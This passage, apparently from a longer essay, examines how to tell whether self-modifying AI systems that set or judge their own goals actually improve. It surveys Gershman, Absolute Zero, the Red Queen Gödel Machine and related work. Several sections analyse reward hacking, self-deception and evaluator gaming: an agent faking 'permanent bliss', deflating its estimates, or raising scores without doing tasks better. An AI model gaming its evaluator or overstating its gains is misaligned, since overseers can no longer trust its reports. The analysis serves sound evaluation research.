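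5. So a system's success by its own standard shows nothing about whether it has improved.

Step 1 holds because, wherever two versions behave differently, someone can write a test that only the new one passes. The word "nearly" allows for changes that no test could detect, even by measuring speed or memory use. A standard that favors the new version need not look contrived. For example, if a program that used to lose money at poker forgets how to play, it improves on two ordinary measures, because it stops losing money and finishes its work sooner.

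Step 4 is a point about probability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an update made a program better. If the program reports a gain 95% of the time after both good and bad updates, the report should leave the observer's estimate at 50%. If a check cut the rate of such reports after bad updates to 5%, the same report should raise the estimate to 95%. A report of a gain is strong evidence only if the program would usually not make it after a bad update.

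The argument's weakest step is from what a system could have claimed to what its claim is worth. Whether a system can claim a gain after things have gone badly depends on when it picks its standard. Someone who shoots at a barn door and then paints a target around the hole never misses, but if she paints the target first she can miss, so a hit is some evidence of her aim. The argument works well against standards that a system picks or revises after seeing the result, but much less well against standards that it announces beforehand and cannot change.

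A system that announces its standard early can still succeed without improving. It might choose a task it could already do, so an observer should check that the earlier version would have failed the same task. It might also set itself 100 hard goals, with a 5% chance of meeting each, and publicise only the five or so it happens to meet. Every claim would be true and every standard would predate the attempt, but anyone who saw only the successes would badly overrate the system. Observers should therefore count the failures too.

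### Wittgenstein's diary

A remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to support and strengthen the triviality argument. In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines someone who wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation. The diarist cannot define the sensation in words. He concentrates on it and writes "S", intending to write "S" again whenever it comes back.

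Suppose the diarist later writes "S" a second time. If "S" just means the sort of sensation he is having now, he cannot be wrong. In the translation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Wittgenstein says that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and concludes that we can't talk about "correct" here. The word "table" has a meaning because people can use it wrongly as well as rightly, but the diarist has no way to use "S" wrongly.

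The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point by separating the source of a statement's meaning from the source of its truth. If someone points at an object and says "This is S", one thing has to settle what "S" means and another has to settle whether the object is S. If the object settles both, the speaker has stated no fact and has at best offered a definition.

Choosing a goal, which settles what would count as success, is likewise separate from judging whether that success has occurred. Suppose a program sets out to write elegant proofs and counts any proof it approves as elegant. The program has no standard it could fail to meet, so its unbroken run of successes is not an achievement, but it is not secretly failing either.

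This analogy has limits. According to the encyclopedia entry, every reading of these passages is controversial, including its own. On its reading, Wittgenstein was concerned with a language that nobody else could understand even in principle, and the common view that he was worried about faulty memory is wrong. A diary in a secret code would not qualify, since someone might crack the code. Engineers usually write an AI system's goals in a programming language or in English, and a system that writes its own goals generally uses the same languages. Other people can read them, so the remark is not an objection to self-chosen goals as such.

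The argument has more force when the standard exists only in the judge's verdicts. A neural network that grades answers comes close to this, because its standard of quality appears only in its grades. Even then, outsiders can sometimes supply a second standard. In Zhou's experiment, a model trained against its own judgement, but a hidden answer key determined which answers were correct, regardless of the model's grades.

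### The climber and the summit

The main reply to the triviality argument is that choosing a goal is different from deciding whether it has been met. A climber chooses her own mountain, and other people may think climbing it is pointless, but if she turns back 100 metres below the summit, she has not reached it, whatever she believes.

The psychologist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, finds goals of this kind in the Guinness Book of World Records. At a competition in Blackpool in 2009, Terry Burrows cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds. Few people share his ambition, but they can still accept the time. Gershman also describes an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which four- and five-year-olds were asked to get pencils attached to a wall. When an adult told the children to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach. When an adult invited them to make a game of it, they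 tended to jump for the high ones. An adult scoring them on speed would have given the children playing the game lower marks, but it was equally clear in both groups whether a child had got a pencil.

The reply defeats the claim that success at a self-chosen goal shows nothing, because the climber's success shows that she could climb that mountain on that day. Her success doesn't show that she climbs better than she did last year, unless she would have failed then, and it gives a swimmer no reason to care. The sceptic can still make the weaker claim that success at a chosen goal may not interest anyone who hasn't chosen it.

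The reply also depends on the goal staying the same. If the climber stops at a ledge and announces that the ledge was her goal all along, her freedom to choose the goal has also let her decide whether she met it. This takes some boldness from a person, but a program that can rewrite its own utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, could do it with a single edit.

A system may be given its goal or choose it, and either the system or someone or something outside it may judge whether the goal has been met, which makes four combinations.

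| | Verdict from outside | Verdict from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given | A chess program wins or loses under the rules | A student marks her own exam |
| Goal chosen | A climber picks a mountain and reaches the top or doesn't | The diarist decides that this is S again |

In software testing, the goal is ordinarily given and the verdict comes from outside, and the same is true of some well-known self-modifying systems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that modify their own code. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks parents from it to produce altered offspring. The agents cannot modify the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents, and scores on coding tasks supplied by people guide the search. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also lets an agent rewrite the part of itself that proposes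 changes, but the tasks and the evaluation protocol stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues remark that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its evaluation too, and in the Red Queen Gödel Machine the evaluators do change.

Testing a system from outside does not guarantee a correct verdict. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes an agent that raised its score without doing the task any better. An outside test must still measure what people care about, and the system must not be able to interfere with it.

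When a system is given a goal and marks its own work, its verdict may be biased, but others can correct it because everyone knows the standard. A teacher can re-mark 20 of a student's self-marked answers and see roughly how far to trust the rest. Zhou's model, for example, marked its own work very generously, as a comparison with the answer key showed.

The climber chooses the goal but does not decide whether it has been met. The sceptic's remaining objections are that the goal may be easy and that failures may go unreported, and an observer can investigate both.

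The triviality argument is strongest when the system both chooses the goal and judges whether it has been met, but even then it matters whether anything else could show the judgment to be wrong. A climber alone on a mountain has to judge for herself whether she is at the top. In fog she might mistake a false summit for the real one, and a later photograph might prove her wrong. Nothing could do the same for the diarist, so Wittgenstein's remark applies to the diarist and not to the climber, although both judge their own success.

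### A rule for choosing goals

Gershman tries to analyze the choice of goal, which so far has been treated as free and not open to further analysis. He works in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Normally a designer decides what earns a reward. In Gershman's version the agent picks a goal state *g*, a situation to reach, and receives a reward of 1 when it is in that state and 0 otherwise.

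The value of the agent's present situation, V, is the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, and the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, then a goal that is one certain step away has a value of 0.9. The agent doesn't know V and relies on a learned estimate, V̂, which may be too high or too low.

Choosing the goal is then a decision problem one level above the problem of reaching it. Its actions are choices of goal, and its state includes facts about the agent itself, such as what it currently expects. Gershman calls the value function of this higher-level problem a *subjective function*. Two agents in the same place can rate the same goal differently because they have learned different things. But whether an agent has reached its goal depends on the state of the environment, so in Gershman's scheme,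 too, the agent chooses its goal without deciding whether the goal has been met.

In a narrow technical sense, he concedes, any subjective function is as good as any other. This is the triviality argument again, one level up. Having allowed agents to choose their goals, the framework contains nothing to favour one way of choosing over another. Gershman therefore brings in five criteria:

- The agent should cover a broad range of goals without going round in circles among a few of them.
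- It should expand that range efficiently, by preferring goals that it can achieve and moving on once it has achieved them.
- It should be able to choose goals with the calculations it already uses to pursue them.
- The rule should be hard to game by self-deception.
- The result should not hang on awkward design decisions, such as whether hunger counts as part of the agent's state.

Gershman calls these criteria intuitive, but not everyone would want all of them. Someone who wanted a machine to fold sheets would not need it to cover a broad range of goals. Gershman accepts that specialists may do well in their niches, and he asks for breadth because he thinks general intelligence requires it.

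An agent that simply chose the goal with the highest value would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman proposes that it should instead look for pleasant surprises. At each step, the agent's prediction error is

δ = R(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where R(s) is the reward in the current state, γ is the discount (0.9 in the example above), and s′ is the next state. The error is positive when things go better than the agent expected. The *expected prediction error*, U, is the discounted sum of all these errors on the way to the goal, and it simplifies to

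U = V − V̂.

For example, if the goal is one step away, V is 0.9. The agent's estimate is 0.3 for its present state and 0.5 for the goal state. Taking the step produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15. On arrival the agent receives 1 where it expected 0.5, an error of 0.5, which the discount reduces to 0.45. The total is 0.6, which is 0.9 − 0.3. If the estimate for the goal state had been 0.8, the errors would have been 0.42 and 0.2, and the discounted total would still have been 0.6. The intermediate estimates cancel out however many steps there are, and only the estimate at the starting point remains. This requires V̂ to stay frozen, or change only slowly, while the agent adds up the errors.

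Once the agent has learned that the goal is worth 0.9, U is zero and the goal loses its appeal. Gershman gives the example of a maze, which people don't want to keep solving by the same route. Hopeless goals are also unattractive, because V and V̂ are both near zero. An overrated goal gets a negative score. The agent is drawn to goals it can reach more easily than it expects. Older curiosity methods often rewarded any surprise, good or bad, and Gershman points out that such an agent may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states.

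An observer could not use U to measure improvement, because U falls as the agent learns. It is zero both for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it knows are out of reach. To tell whether the agent is getting better, an observer would have to look at V, which measures how often and how quickly the agent reaches its goals.

### Is it hard to game?

Gershman's fourth criterion bears most directly on the triviality argument. An agent that sets its own rewards could make every state rewarding and live in permanent bliss. He argues that expected prediction error removes the incentive to do this. If every state has a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of any state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the agent knows this, its estimate V̂ is also 10, so the expected prediction error U is zero and the agent gains nothing from the bliss.

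The condition "if the agent knows this" is important. At the moment of switching, the agent's estimate is still 0.3, and the agent treats that estimate as fixed when it adds up the errors, so U is 9.7, far more than the 0.6 from the honest goal. The attraction fades as the estimate catches up, but an agent that could raise its rewards without limit could get the same jump again by raising them further. A cap on rewards would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop an agent that could erase its estimates and be surprised again.

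An agent can also cheat by lowering its expectations. If V stays at 0.9 and the agent lowers its estimate from 0.3 to 0, U rises to 0.9, though the agent has become no better at anything. Gershman answers that an agent that inflates its errors, for example by learning slowly, will collect less value. That is usually right, because an agent with poor estimates tends to choose poor actions. But his answer fails if the agent can act on one set of estimates and score its goals with a lower set, like a student who studies thoroughly but expects to fail, and so is delighted by every pass. Gershman wants the agent to use the same calculations to choose goals and to pursue them, which makes this kind of cheating harder.

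A further difficulty comes from his own refinement. Agents should still prefer better outcomes once they have learned everything, so Gershman mixes U with V:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, the honest goal scores 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.66, while permanent bliss scores 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, even after the agent has fully learned to expect it. An honest goal with a much larger surprise could still outscore bliss. But once an agent has learned a goal, that goal is worth only α times its value, and no state of affairs has a higher value than one in which everything earns the maximum reward. Gershman is right that bliss drives the expected prediction error to zero, but he uses this to defend the mixed function, in which αV remains. In a footnote he suggests that differences in α might explain why some people are more prone to self-deception than others,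 which fits this calculation well.

Gershman's formal version prevents permanent bliss because the agent can choose only which single state to reach. But he says extending the scheme to richer rewards is straightforward, and the extended version would need some other protection. Other researchers who let a system learn its own training signal usually tie that signal to an objective measure of performance so that the system cannot simply give itself a perfect score. Gershman observes that such signals are not truly subjective. He is right, but the outside measure makes them difficult to game. His own proposal keeps an outside check on whether the agent has reached its goal but drops the one on whether the goal was worth choosing.

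Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and he reports no computational experiments with it. Evidence of what happens when systems set their own goals has to come from other work.

### Goals that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on problems the models made up. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. The model proposes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to find the true output. The same model then has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python checks the answer. The researchers started the process with a single program that returns whatever it receives.

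The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct solution. When it proposes a problem, its reward is zero if it always or never solves the problem itself, and otherwise one minus its success rate. This formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the model solves very rarely, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. A problem that the model solves half the time gets 0.5, and one that it solves one time in ten gets 0.9. A program that returned the last digit of a long, messy calculation might also get about 0.9, because one guess in ten would be right, though the model would learn little from guessing.

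Under such a scheme, the model's success rate on its own problems is a poor measure of progress. As the model gets better, the reward pushes it to invent harder problems, so its success rate might stay level or even fall. The evidence of improvement comes from nine standard coding and mathematics tests that people had written and the model had not trained on. A seven-billion-parameter model specialised for code rose from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on these tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every practice problem was about code. The best earlier model that Zhao and colleagues compared, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, averaged 48.6.

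The gain was uneven. Three of the four models that had trained on mathematics problems still did better at mathematics, and a general-purpose version of the model lost 1.9 points on one of the coding tests after practising on its own problems. With a different base model, Llama 3.1, self-set practice raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-selected problems raised it to 20.5. Llama also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, which neither Python nor the nine tests would have caught because they check only answers.

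Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, gave an agent goals of its own in a small grid world with rooms, objects and hidden rules about how the objects interact. The environment offers no rewards during training. One component explores and looks for situations that the agent will find hard to reproduce. Another predicts how often the agent would fail at each of them after several practice attempts. The system then picks a goal with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90% for the agent to attempt. It judges success by comparing the state the agent reaches with the goal state. In the main version, the agent succeeds when the grid contains the same number of each kind of object as the goal does.

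This system, too, aims to keep its own failure rate in the middle, so Pappalardo set aside 100,000 combinations of goal, rules and objects and tested the agent on these unseen tasks. Given 20 attempts at each task, the agent reached more than twice as many goals as either an agent that moved at random or one trained with DIAYN, an established method that rewards an agent for developing skills that are easy to tell apart. Its average reward rose up to threefold within 30 attempts at a new task. However, it failed at the hardest tasks, and in two of the three sets of tests it earned no reward on 60% of them.

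The agent picked its goals, but Pappalardo decided what could count as a goal. In a second version, reaching a goal meant reproducing the exact layout of the grid and the agent's position. On a task that required opening a locked door, the agent that had practised with object counts earned an average of 0.75, and the one that had practised with exact layouts earned 0.02. In a large empty room, the agent that had practised with exact layouts did better, scoring 0.53 against 0.23. Pappalardo's definition of a goal therefore partly determined what the agent would be good at, before the agent had chosen any goals.

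### Agents left to themselves

In both of those systems, a program could check every goal. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) removed that limit in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tools for reading and writing files and a memory file that persisted between runs. When the user set no task, the agent had to choose one. Its choices included a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, and several programs for detecting square numbers, which are common exercises in such models' training data. Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one on the next run.

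Nachkov and colleagues judged that the agent solved its own tasks very well, and that its weak point was choosing them. This was their impression from reading the runs. They report no scores, and they describe the evaluation of agents that set their own tasks as an open problem. If the agent had kept a tally of completed tasks, the tally would have gone up with every new square-number checker. An outsider could have confirmed that each checker worked, but the agent would have been no more capable at the end than at the start. Independently checking each task doesn't show that a system has improved if the system can choose tasks it could already do.

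Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, dealt with this problem by letting each agent act freely for 30 hours and then testing it. They put 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions encouraged curiosity but mentioned no task or score. Every hour the island reset and the agent's session restarted, so only the agent's files carried over.

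The agents built towers, drew patterns, tried to climb the Spire (the highest point), invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran small experiments. They judged their own successes during this time. Afterwards, the researchers gave each agent one hour on each of four goals and compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents with blank memory files. Both groups used the same underlying model, so any difference had to come from the files.

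| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Move objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from below | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build one tall tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

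Cloos and colleagues also tested whether particular notes were responsible for agents' scores. The island starts with enough blocks for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its tower count fell from six to two, while its other scores hardly changed. Another agent took 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire with its notes on throwing in mid-jump, and 19 minutes without them. Six agents had discovered that technique, which the simulator's designers had not known was possible.

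The blank-memory agents answer the objection about easy goals, because they show what an agent could do without the 30 hours. The choice of exam is more open to question. The researchers had built the rock trick into the island to see whether agents would find it, and one of the four goals rewarded agents that had. It was fair to test for things the island made possible, but a different exam would have ranked the agents differently. Agent 12 spent most of its time drawing with cubes. In each of 25 consecutive hours it made a shape chosen because it was missing from its list, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It did very well at drawing new shapes, but it never stepped onto a raised platform, either during its 30 hours or in the exam.

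The agents did not always judge themselves favourably. One agent recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked and found that the cycles had been too quick for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The agent was judging its own performance, but a catch required the cube to be in flight, and the timings could show that it had not been.

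Other mistakes persisted. Agent 7 had written in its notes that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. This was false, but an agent that followed the note would rarely have had a chance to find out. Agent 7 was one of the weakest tower builders in its group, and its towers got taller when the researchers erased the note.

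## Comparing versions when the test changes too

Suppose a system works on three tasks, A, B and C, and picks a new goal for itself at each step.

| Version | Goal chosen | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | A | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The system meets every goal it sets, gaining a point on B, then on C, then on A. At each step a second task also improves and only the third gets worse. Yet version 4 has the same scores as version 1.

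No fixed measure of these scores could show a gain at all three steps, because version 4 would then have to score higher than version 1, and the two are identical. For example, the total of the three scores stays at 6, and B alone goes from 2 to 3 to 1 to 2. The system appears to gain at every step only because it judges each step by the goal it has just adopted.

A system like this can also end up worse off, as the series of chess and poker machines did. If the score that falls at each step fell by 3 points instead of 2, the system would still meet all three goals but would finish one point lower on every task.

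Schaul's outside observer, who applies one measure throughout, would spot this easily. Without an agreed measure, an observer can still sometimes rule out cycles.

### No worse at anything

One version dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. For example, a version that scores (3, 3, 1) on tasks A, B and C dominates one that scores (3, 2, 1). An observer who cares mostly about A and one who cares mostly about C don't have to agree on how to weight the tasks, because no weighting makes the change a loss. A series of versions that each dominate the one before also can't lead back to an earlier version, since the total score rises at every step.

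However, it often can't rank the versions. None of the versions in the opening example dominates any other, and dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If an update were equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently of the others, the chance of raising all the scores on a ten-task list would be about 1 in 1,000.

Chance variation also makes versions harder to compare. An agent that passes about 80% of its tasks will usually pass a slightly different set on each run, so it will seem to have got worse at something even if it hasn't changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures this variation by repeatedly rescoring an unchanged agent. A difference between two versions is meaningful only if it is larger than that variation.

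Engineers can relax the rule and accept an update that loses a little on some tasks, which is sensible when a one-point loss comes with a fifty-point gain elsewhere. But if each update may lose one point on any task, fifty updates could lose fifty points on the same task, even though each one passed the check.

Dominance also depends on the list of tasks staying the same. In the opening example, the system could leave out whichever task got worse at each step. At the first step it would test itself only on B and C, where its scores rise from (2, 1) to (3, 2). It would test itself on A and C at the second step, and on A and B at the third. Each version would then dominate the previous one on the tasks tested, but the system would still end up where it started.

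### Keeping every old solution

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) avoids this problem by never dropping a task. It accepts a new task and a change to its own program only if the changed program solves the new task and every earlier one, and the unchanged program fails the new one.

If a score of 3 counts as solving a task, version 1 in the opening example solves only A. PowerPlay would reject version 2, which solves B but no longer solves A, and would keep looking for a version that solves both. The system still chooses its own tasks, but it can't give up old ones to solve new ones. After 100 accepted steps, it can solve at least 100 tasks that it had to add one at a time.

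Those 100 things may be worthless. A program could learn to answer "92" when given the number 4,817, then "15" when given 4,818, and so on indefinitely. The old program fails each new task and the new one solves it, so the list grows without the program learning anything most people would want. The rule shows that the system has lost nothing on its list and added something, but not whether the addition was worth having.

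The rule protects only skills that someone tests. Pu and colleagues point out that an update may damage an untested ability without anyone noticing. They cite an experiment with agents that worked through four streams of changing tasks. In two of the systems, edits to shared instructions or files interfered with earlier tasks or tasks the agents had not yet seen. A third system stored separate lessons and retrieved the ones that seemed relevant, but it had trouble when two similar requests needed different procedures.

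Ordinary software tests leave large gaps of this kind. In a study that Pu and colleagues cite, the existing tests for a small coding agent rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour. Tests built to catch such changes rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left its behaviour unchanged. Not every change in behaviour does harm, but an observer relying on the existing tests would have missed roughly three quarters of these changes.

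Retesting everything also takes a lot of computation. A system that adds 1,000 tasks one at a time and rechecks all the earlier ones at each step performs about 500,000 rechecks.

A system should give up some old solutions. If a company changes its refund policy, an agent's old answers about refunds become wrong. EvoPathBench, another benchmark in Pu and colleagues' survey, includes sequences of tasks in which a rule is later reversed. A system that never gives up a solution would fail those sequences, so someone has to decide which old tasks still count. That decision, which the system itself may make, changes the measure.

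### Testing every version on every test

An observer who has saved every version and every test can run all the versions on all the tests. The table at the start of this section is a small example. The cycle is visible there because the first and last rows are the same, whereas the system's own log contains only the three numbers that went up.

Researchers who simulate evolution have long needed comparisons like this. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that species adapt to one another rather than to a fixed standard. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In a simulation where predators and prey evolve together, the predators might catch half the prey in both generation 1 and generation 50. That could happen if both sides had become much faster, if both had become slower, or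 if neither had changed.

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They tested current individuals against their opponents' ancestors. If the predators of generation 50 catch 90% of the prey from generation 1, they have improved against that prey, even though they still catch only half of the prey in their own generation.

In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), Thomas Miconi distinguished three kinds of progress that coevolution studies had conflated. Progress is local if performance improves against current opponents, historical if it improves against previous opponents, and global if it improves against all possible opponents.

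In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock makes local progress, because each choice beats the one before it. She makes no historical progress, because her latest choice loses to the paper she played two turns earlier. In a more complicated game, a player could memorise a winning reply to every past opponent and have no idea what to do against a new one. She would have made historical progress but not necessarily global progress.

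According to Miconi, inferring global progress from historical progress is a mistake like testing a program on its own training data. A player's ancestors fought the past opponents it is tested against, and it inherited whatever worked. A win over an opponent from outside the family line is better evidence of global progress. But nobody can test a player against every possible opponent, so a claim of global progress always rests on a sample.

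A rating system can replace the full grid when the grid would take too many evaluations. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evolved two populations of programs. Task agents solved geometry problems, and optimizers rewrote both the task agents and one another. Liu and colleagues could score the task agents with a fixed function but had none for the optimizers. The gains that two optimizers made on different generations of task agents were not comparable, because raising a strong agent's score by a point may be much harder than raising a weak one's.

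They solved this by giving several optimizers the same task agents to rewrite, seeing whose versions scored highest, and updating each optimizer's Elo rating. Elo is the system chess organisations use to rate players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 76% of the points in their games.

An Elo rating represents strength as a single number, so it can't capture a cycle. If each version in the opening example "beats" another when it scores higher on two of the three tasks, version 2 beats version 1, version 3 beats version 2, and version 1 beats version 3. Elo would rate them all about equal, which is a fair summary of their overall records but doesn't show which version beats which. A rating also depends on what else is in the pool, so the highest-rated optimizer may not be the best choice for other work. Liu and colleagues took their highest-rated optimizer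 out of the system and ran it alone on three problems. It often outperformed a human-designed optimizer on two of them but did worse on the third.

The same kind of grid works when the test is a judge that changes. Pu and colleagues recommend saving copies of the old and new systems and scoring both with the old and new evaluators. If a system's score goes from 60 to 75 while its evaluator also changes, the gain could come from either change or both.

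| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 72 |
| New version | 62 | 75 |

The new version gains 2 points under the old evaluator and 3 under the new one. The other 12 or 13 points are drift, caused by the change of evaluator. This is a realistic worry, since Pu and colleagues cite work in which AI graders became more permissive though the systems they graded had not become more capable.

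The two evaluators' scores may also change in opposite directions. If the new evaluator had given the old version 78, the system would have improved by 2 points on one measure and declined by 3 on the other. Rescoring reveals this conflict, but, as Pu and colleagues say, settling it requires a reference that is independent of the system and its evaluators.

Keeping one evaluator throughout would not remove the need for such a reference. Gong and colleagues distinguish an evaluator that drifts from one that stays fixed but has a bias. The fixed one produces comparable scores, but if it were biased toward long answers, for example, it would favour the longer answer in every comparison.

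### A system that replaces its own judges

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a self-modifying system that deliberately changes its evaluators and tries to keep its comparisons meaningful. In a blog post about an earlier version, the researchers acknowledge the advantage of a fixed test, which is that "improvement" stops meaning anything if the target keeps changing. But in their experiments, searches with a fixed evaluator eventually stalled because all the strong candidates looked about the same. Some work, such as writing papers, also has no automatic test.

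The system searches through a growing collection of workspaces. Each contains the code for agents that do tasks, agents that judge the results, and a "meta-agent" that edits the whole workspace to produce a new one. The search tests a workspace on one task at a time and usually records a pass or a fail. To choose which workspace to edit next, it pools each workspace's results with those of all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

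To keep a candidate from winning on a few lucky results, the search ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their pass rate, set so that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is higher. A candidate that passes 8 of 10 tests gets an estimate of about 53%, while one that passes 80 of 100 gets about 73%.

Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods called epochs and freeze the evaluators within each one. For example, one AI reviewer judges every paper that the writing agents produce during an epoch, and an agent can't do better by influencing the reviewer. At the end of the epoch, the current reviewer competes with new reviewers from the search. All of them are judged against an anchor, here human decisions to accept or reject a set of real papers. The reviewer with the best cautious estimate of performance against the anchor takes over, and the current one stays if there is a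 tie.

Other kinds of work have other anchors. The proof grader's anchor is mathematical proofs that human graders had already marked. For code reviewers, the anchor is code changes whose correct verdicts are known, and for coding agents, it is tests that a computer can run.

When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. If a coding agent has passed 30 automated tests and received 20 approvals from the old reviewer, it keeps the 30 passes and loses the 20 approvals. The system can then have the new reviewer judge the agent's saved work. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new reviewer took over. When the old scores were erased, the order changed permanently, although the strongest family line of agents survived.

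Because rescoring costs money, the intervals between possible replacements keep doubling. If the system considers a replacement after 1,000 evaluations, it considers the next ones after 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Even if it rescored everything each time, rescoring would take at most twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

These rules allow fair comparisons within an epoch, but whether agents can be compared between epochs depends on their role. Coding agents face the same automated tests throughout, and reviewers and graders keep the same anchor, so Iacob and colleagues can name the best agent of the whole search for each of these roles. They name no overall best paper writer or proof writer during the search, because those agents have no anchor. A writer with a 60% acceptance rate from one reviewer isn't necessarily better than a writer with a 40% rate from a later, stricter reviewer.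 For these roles, they pick a winner in each epoch and then compare the winners using a separate, fixed panel of judges.

In one control experiment by Iacob and colleagues, the reviewer never changed. The writer ended up with all 75 of its test papers accepted, but the reviewer agreed with the anchor only 78% of the time. In the full system, the writer got 90% of its papers accepted by a reviewer that agreed with the anchor about 95% of the time (uncertain by about ten points). They warn that the two acceptance rates are not comparable, so the perfect score doesn't show that the first writer was better.

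### Results on code, papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues tested the coding version on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks, 28 of which they kept hidden until the search was over. The best coder from the Red Queen Gödel Machine passed 23 of the hidden tasks (82.1%), and the best coder from a similar search with fixed evaluators passed 21 (75.0%). If both coders had a 79% chance of passing each task, their scores would still differ by two or more tasks more than half the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the Red Queen Gödel Machine's search is better.

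The gain is also hard to credit to better reviewing. The code reviewer changed 11 times, and its score on the anchor rose from 0.03 to 0.48. But the best coder in the search appeared after only three of those changes. Every reviewer before the last one approved more than 80% of the faulty code it reviewed, and Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The benefit may have come from shared parts of the program, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer.

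On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the Red Queen system passed 71.7% of 166 hidden tasks and the baseline passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The Red Queen system's clearer advantage was that its search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the chunks of text that language models process).

A robotics experiment changed the tasks but kept the scoring the same. Agents wrote reward functions that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Five searches added obstacles to the course partway through, then wider ones, and five did not. Iacob and colleagues then had the agents write rewards for jumping, which had played no part in the search. All five searches with obstacles produced robots that could jump, compared with three of the five without. The average jumping score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. The obstacles were used only during the search, and both groups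 took the same final test, so the problem that affects the paper writers doesn't arise here.

For paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The panel accepted an average of 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator baseline and 40.5% from the best Red Queen writer. The best writer took about five times as much searching to find, but a Red Queen writer found with roughly the same amount of searching as the baseline still reached 38.8%.

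| Reviewer on the panel | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from an earlier project | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from earlier published search | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the Red Queen writers and might have favoured them. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% for the baseline and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer, so the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer. All four reviewers accepted more papers from the best Red Queen writer than from the baseline, so the result is similar to dominance, with reviewers in place of tasks.

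However, all four reviewers on the panel were automated and ran on GPT-5.5, the same model that powered the writers, so they may share blind spots. Some of the changes that led to the best writer also dealt with formatting, including one that set a longer target length and others that recovered papers the system had mangled when saving them. Those changes could raise the acceptance rate without improving the research. Nobody showed the papers to human reviewers, so the experiment is evidence that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but it provides little evidence about whether they got better at science.

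For mathematical proofs, whether the best Red Queen prover beat the human-designed system depends on how the results are scored. On 20 Olympiad problems, the prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for the human-designed system and 3.73 for the baseline. But the human-designed system earned full marks on 55.0% of its graded proofs, compared with 48.3% for the Red Queen prover. One of the three graders also came from the Red Queen search. Without that grader, the prover's average drops to 4.03, just below the human-designed system's 4.08 but still above the baseline's 3.60.

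### How much each change can cost

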